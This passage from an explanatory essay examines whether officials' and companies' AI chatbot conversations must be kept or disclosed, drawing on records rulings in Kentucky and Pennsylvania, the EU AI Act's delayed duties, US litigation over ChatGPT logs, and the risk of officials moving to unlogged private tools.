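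These rules sensibly keep millions of trivial searches out of the archives, but they could also remove the evidence that matters most here. If the Leeds manager worked for a federal agency, the four-page case for closure would be a record because she sent it to the board. The mixed reply she got first and deleted would probably not be a record, because she never used it.

In November 2025 a journalist lost an appeal under Kentucky's public records law for ChatGPT histories from the Louisville mayor's office. The Kentucky Attorney General's *25-ORD-365* (2025) treats the prompts as notes and the replies as preliminary drafts, both of which are exempt from disclosure. The replies count as drafts because city policy requires a human to review everything the AI produces. The Attorney General left open whether a reply could be a final document in a city without such a policy.

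Pennsylvania's open records office largely sided with the state government in a similar dispute in February 2026, as WPSU's *Public access to Pennsylvania officials' AI conversations may be limited* (2026) reports. The governor's office had argued that officials' AI chats were personal notes and "internal, predecisional deliberations", but it released one log, in which an employee asked ChatGPT about a think tank's housing proposals and whether they had worked in other states. ChatGPT's glowing reply resembled parts of the governor's later housing plan. The administration said the chat "did not meaningfully influence decision-making". That may well be true, since such proposals are common, but outsiders can't check it from one log.

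Officials elsewhere have had to disclose more. In Washington state, a reporter obtained thousands of pages of local officials' ChatGPT conversations, including talking points and responses to auditors' recommendations. The UNC School of Government's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Public Records Act* interprets North Carolina's law as covering both prompts and replies when officials use AI for their duties.

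The exemption for "predecisional" material is meant to let officials think freely before they decide. If an official had already decided when she asked a chatbot for reasons, her prompt wasn't predecisional, so the exemption arguably shouldn't protect it. But a requester would need to know when she decided, and the chat may be the only evidence of that.

### What the EU's AI Act requires now

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, including those used in employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. Unlike freedom of information laws, the Act covers private firms as well as public bodies. Most of these duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), delayed them, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The dates below are from the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation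 Timeline*.

| Duty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| High-risk systems must log events automatically, and the organisations using them must keep the logs | Postponed to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery |
| Organisations must tell people when a listed high-risk system helps to make decisions about them | Postponed to December 2027 |
| Organisations must explain, on request, the part a high-risk system played in a significant decision about a person | Formally in force, but probably of little use until December 2027 |
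| Publishers must disclose that AI wrote a text informing the public about matters of public interest | In force since August 2026 |

The EU postponed part of the AI Act, but not Article 86, which contains the right to an explanation. That right covers only high-risk systems, though, and the rules that define those are in the postponed part. The compliance guide *EU AI Act Article 86* describes it as a right to learn the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. A firm could meet that by explaining its official reasons, without revealing how many of the AI's replies it had rejected.

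The disclosure rule for public-interest text exempts text that a human has reviewed and for which somebody takes editorial responsibility. A ministry can therefore publish a chatbot's case for a policy without disclosing the AI's part, provided an official has checked the text and somebody takes that responsibility. As in Louisville, and under Britain's Article 22C, human involvement reduces what outsiders are entitled to know. These rules are based on the assumption that the human acts as a check on the machine. When the human has already decided and wants the machine's support, the rules shield that person from scrutiny.

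Even after 2027, the Act would rarely cover a memo like the one about Leeds. If the insurer had an office in Dublin, a system that chose which employees to dismiss would probably count as high-risk, but a general chatbot that wrote four pages on whether to close the office probably wouldn't.

### Private firms

The insurer doesn't have to answer freedom of information requests or tell the public why it closed an office. Its internal justifications usually come out only if someone sues or a regulator demands them. A dismissed employee who sues, for example, might obtain the memo if it is relevant to the claim.

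It is less certain whether she could also get the chat. American courts protect "work product", meaning material someone prepares for a lawsuit. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner, a court has extended this protection to a plaintiff's ChatGPT conversations, rejecting the reasoning of a federal ruling from February 2026. But the court ordered the plaintiff to disclose which of the other side's documents it had shared with ChatGPT. In June, a New York judge blocked a subpoena for another litigant's ChatGPT records on similar grounds, according to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026).

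These rulings concern people who used ChatGPT for their lawsuits. A manager who asks for a board memo before anyone has threatened to sue would have a weaker claim to protection. A firm that expects a lawsuit could have its lawyers request the assessment instead and argue that the whole exchange was preparation for litigation, and firms with the most to hide would have the most reason to do so.

### Would disclosure drive people to unlogged tools?

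If officials know that journalists can read their prompts, they may use a chatbot on their own phones. The U.S. Army (2025) warned in guidance to its staff that AI tools could help people get around records rules "on a large scale", and told those running its systems to capture prompts. lexingtonky.news' *Kentucky Supreme Court limits public records access on private devices* reports a ruling that the state's records law doesn't cover board members' messages on their own devices, even about official business. The ruling concerned e-mails and texts, but an official could argue that it also covers chatbot conversations on private devices.

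Disclosure could also discourage good uses of AI. An official who asks for the strongest case against her own plan is being careful, but the prompt might look like secret doubt if a newspaper published it. Kentucky's exemption exists to protect this kind of frank thinking.

Judging by the Washington logs, fear of disclosure doesn't always keep staff away from official tools. But those officials may not have realised that anyone could request their chats, and they may be more careful now.

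Missing records can count against the decision-maker, but only if somebody notices the gap. In the census case, an incomplete record helped the challengers investigate what lay behind the official reasons. Under Chenery, a court has no basis for upholding an agency's action if the agency kept no record of its reasons. But a manager who makes her first attempts at a justification on a private AI account may leave no gap for anyone to notice.

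A missing log is also weak evidence where nobody has to keep one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an investigator initially thinks an analysis is equally likely to be honest or made to fit the decision. If the law requires logs, perhaps 5% of honest officials lack one, compared with 40% of dishonest ones. A missing log should then raise the investigator's suspicion from 50% to 89%. If logs are optional, perhaps 70% of honest officials and 80% of dishonest ones lack one, so suspicion should rise only to 53%. Louisville is closer to the second case, because the Attorney General's decision repeats an older view that officials may destroy or keep such notes "at will".

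This answer therefore depends on a clear duty to keep every AI session about a decision, including unused replies, and on a ban on doing such work with private tools. The law could require officials to keep the logs without publishing them. If only an auditor or a judge could read the logs, officials would have less reason to fear embarrassment and less excuse for using their own phones, though someone who meant to deceive the auditor would still have a motive to use a private phone.
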